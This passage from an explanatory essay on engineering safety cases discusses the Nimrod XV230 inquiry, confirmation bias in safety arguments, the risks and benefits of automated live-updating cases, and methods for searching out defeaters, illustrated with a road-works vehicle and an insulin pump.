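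A live display can make the argument look more certain than it is. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about the "illusion of pictures", in which complex coloured diagrams make people overconfident. Constant updates could strengthen the effect. Suppose only 60 of a case's 500 claims are linked to live data, but the screen shows all 500 in green. A manager might think software is checking every claim when it is checking only 12% of them. The display should use a different colour for claims that people judged at approval, and show when someone last reviewed each one.

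### Cases written to confirm safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009.

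Haddon-Cave explains that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the original manufacturers, and that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it. The case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, but officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe.

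Leveson sees this as a problem with safety cases themselves. She argues that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, then leads them to overlook the dangers. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe.

Leveson also claims that the Nimrod inquiry placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. That goes further than Haddon-Cave, who lists the safety case as one of seven factors, alongside poor design, a history of fuel leaks and cuts in funding. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommends keeping them under the name "risk cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

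Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, disputes Leveson's claim in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data don't support her. He accepts the point about confirmation bias, but says British and Australian regulators deal with it by challenging each case rigorously.

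Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases but also consider confirmation bias a credible objection to them. They reject the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports findings that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

Automation could make the bias worse by making favourable evidence easier to find. Suppose G2 is false, and each of five possible indicators has a 70% chance of revealing this. A team that chose one before seeing any data would miss the problem 30% of the time. If the indicators were independent, a team that tried all five would find at least one that looked good 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If the team kept only the indicators that looked good, the software would then report the reassuring result every day. Developers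 can reduce this risk by choosing indicators before they see the data and recording those they reject.

But automation might have helped with the Nimrod. Software could have marked the top claim as unsupported while 40% of the risks remained open, making the case harder to sign off. An indicator for fuel leaks could have counted against the case long before the fire. However, Haddon-Cave says that people had come to treat the leaks as normal, and the same people might have set the indicator's threshold too high for the leaks to trigger it.

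### Looking for reasons to doubt

Engineers can counter the bias by searching deliberately for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, illustrated here with the road-works case:

- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. If a car failed to detect a closure last night, this counts against G2.
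- An **undermining** defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The test results in Sn1 would be unreliable if engineers had used the detector itself to label the images.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the reasoning. The car might detect the cones, plan a clear path and stop when unsure, yet still ignore a worker's hand signals, so G1 doesn't follow from the other claims.

Hawkins's revised method, from the University of York, makes this search part of writing the case. The engineer writes one level of the argument, lists significant challenges to it, and deals with them before starting the next level. Depending on the challenge, the engineer may rebut it, change the system or the argument, add evidence about how the team did its work, or arrange checks during operation. Independent reviewers then look for challenges that the engineer missed.

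Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump whose hazard log listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge to the case was that the log might be incomplete, and experience with earlier pumps showed that some patients were allergic to the materials. The revised case adds allergic reactions, an argument that the search for hazards was thorough, and a way for users to report new hazards. At the road works, the same challenge would give the developer a reason to set up a reporting line for road crews, though it might not lead anyone to think of an overhead cable.

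The pump is a simple example, and Hawkins has not yet tested the method on complex systems or with independent developers. He also believes that better safety cases will come mainly from a better process rather than from new notations or tools. If he is right, making a case executable won't improve it much unless its authors also look for ways it could be wrong.

The search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, can become a formality. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, found that this search had no standard structure, and grouped real defeaters into seven categories to provide one. Gohar and colleagues add that poor records let companies game an audit. For example, a developer could list fifty trivial doubts, answer them all and appear thorough.

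Software could at least make unanswered doubts harder to ignore. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until engineers have refuted each defeater, meaning a doubt about the case, or accepted it as a residual doubt. An executable case could apply this rule automatically. But if every new doubt grounded the fleet, engineers might hesitate to report any. The paper proposes dealing with the most important defeaters first, and a developer could similarly match the response to the danger, from a review within a month to an immediate stop.

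A developer could also measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in the safety case. Suppose the reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors, along with 12 genuine ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the case had about 20 genuine errors (12 ÷ 0.6), and about 8 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the developer can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.
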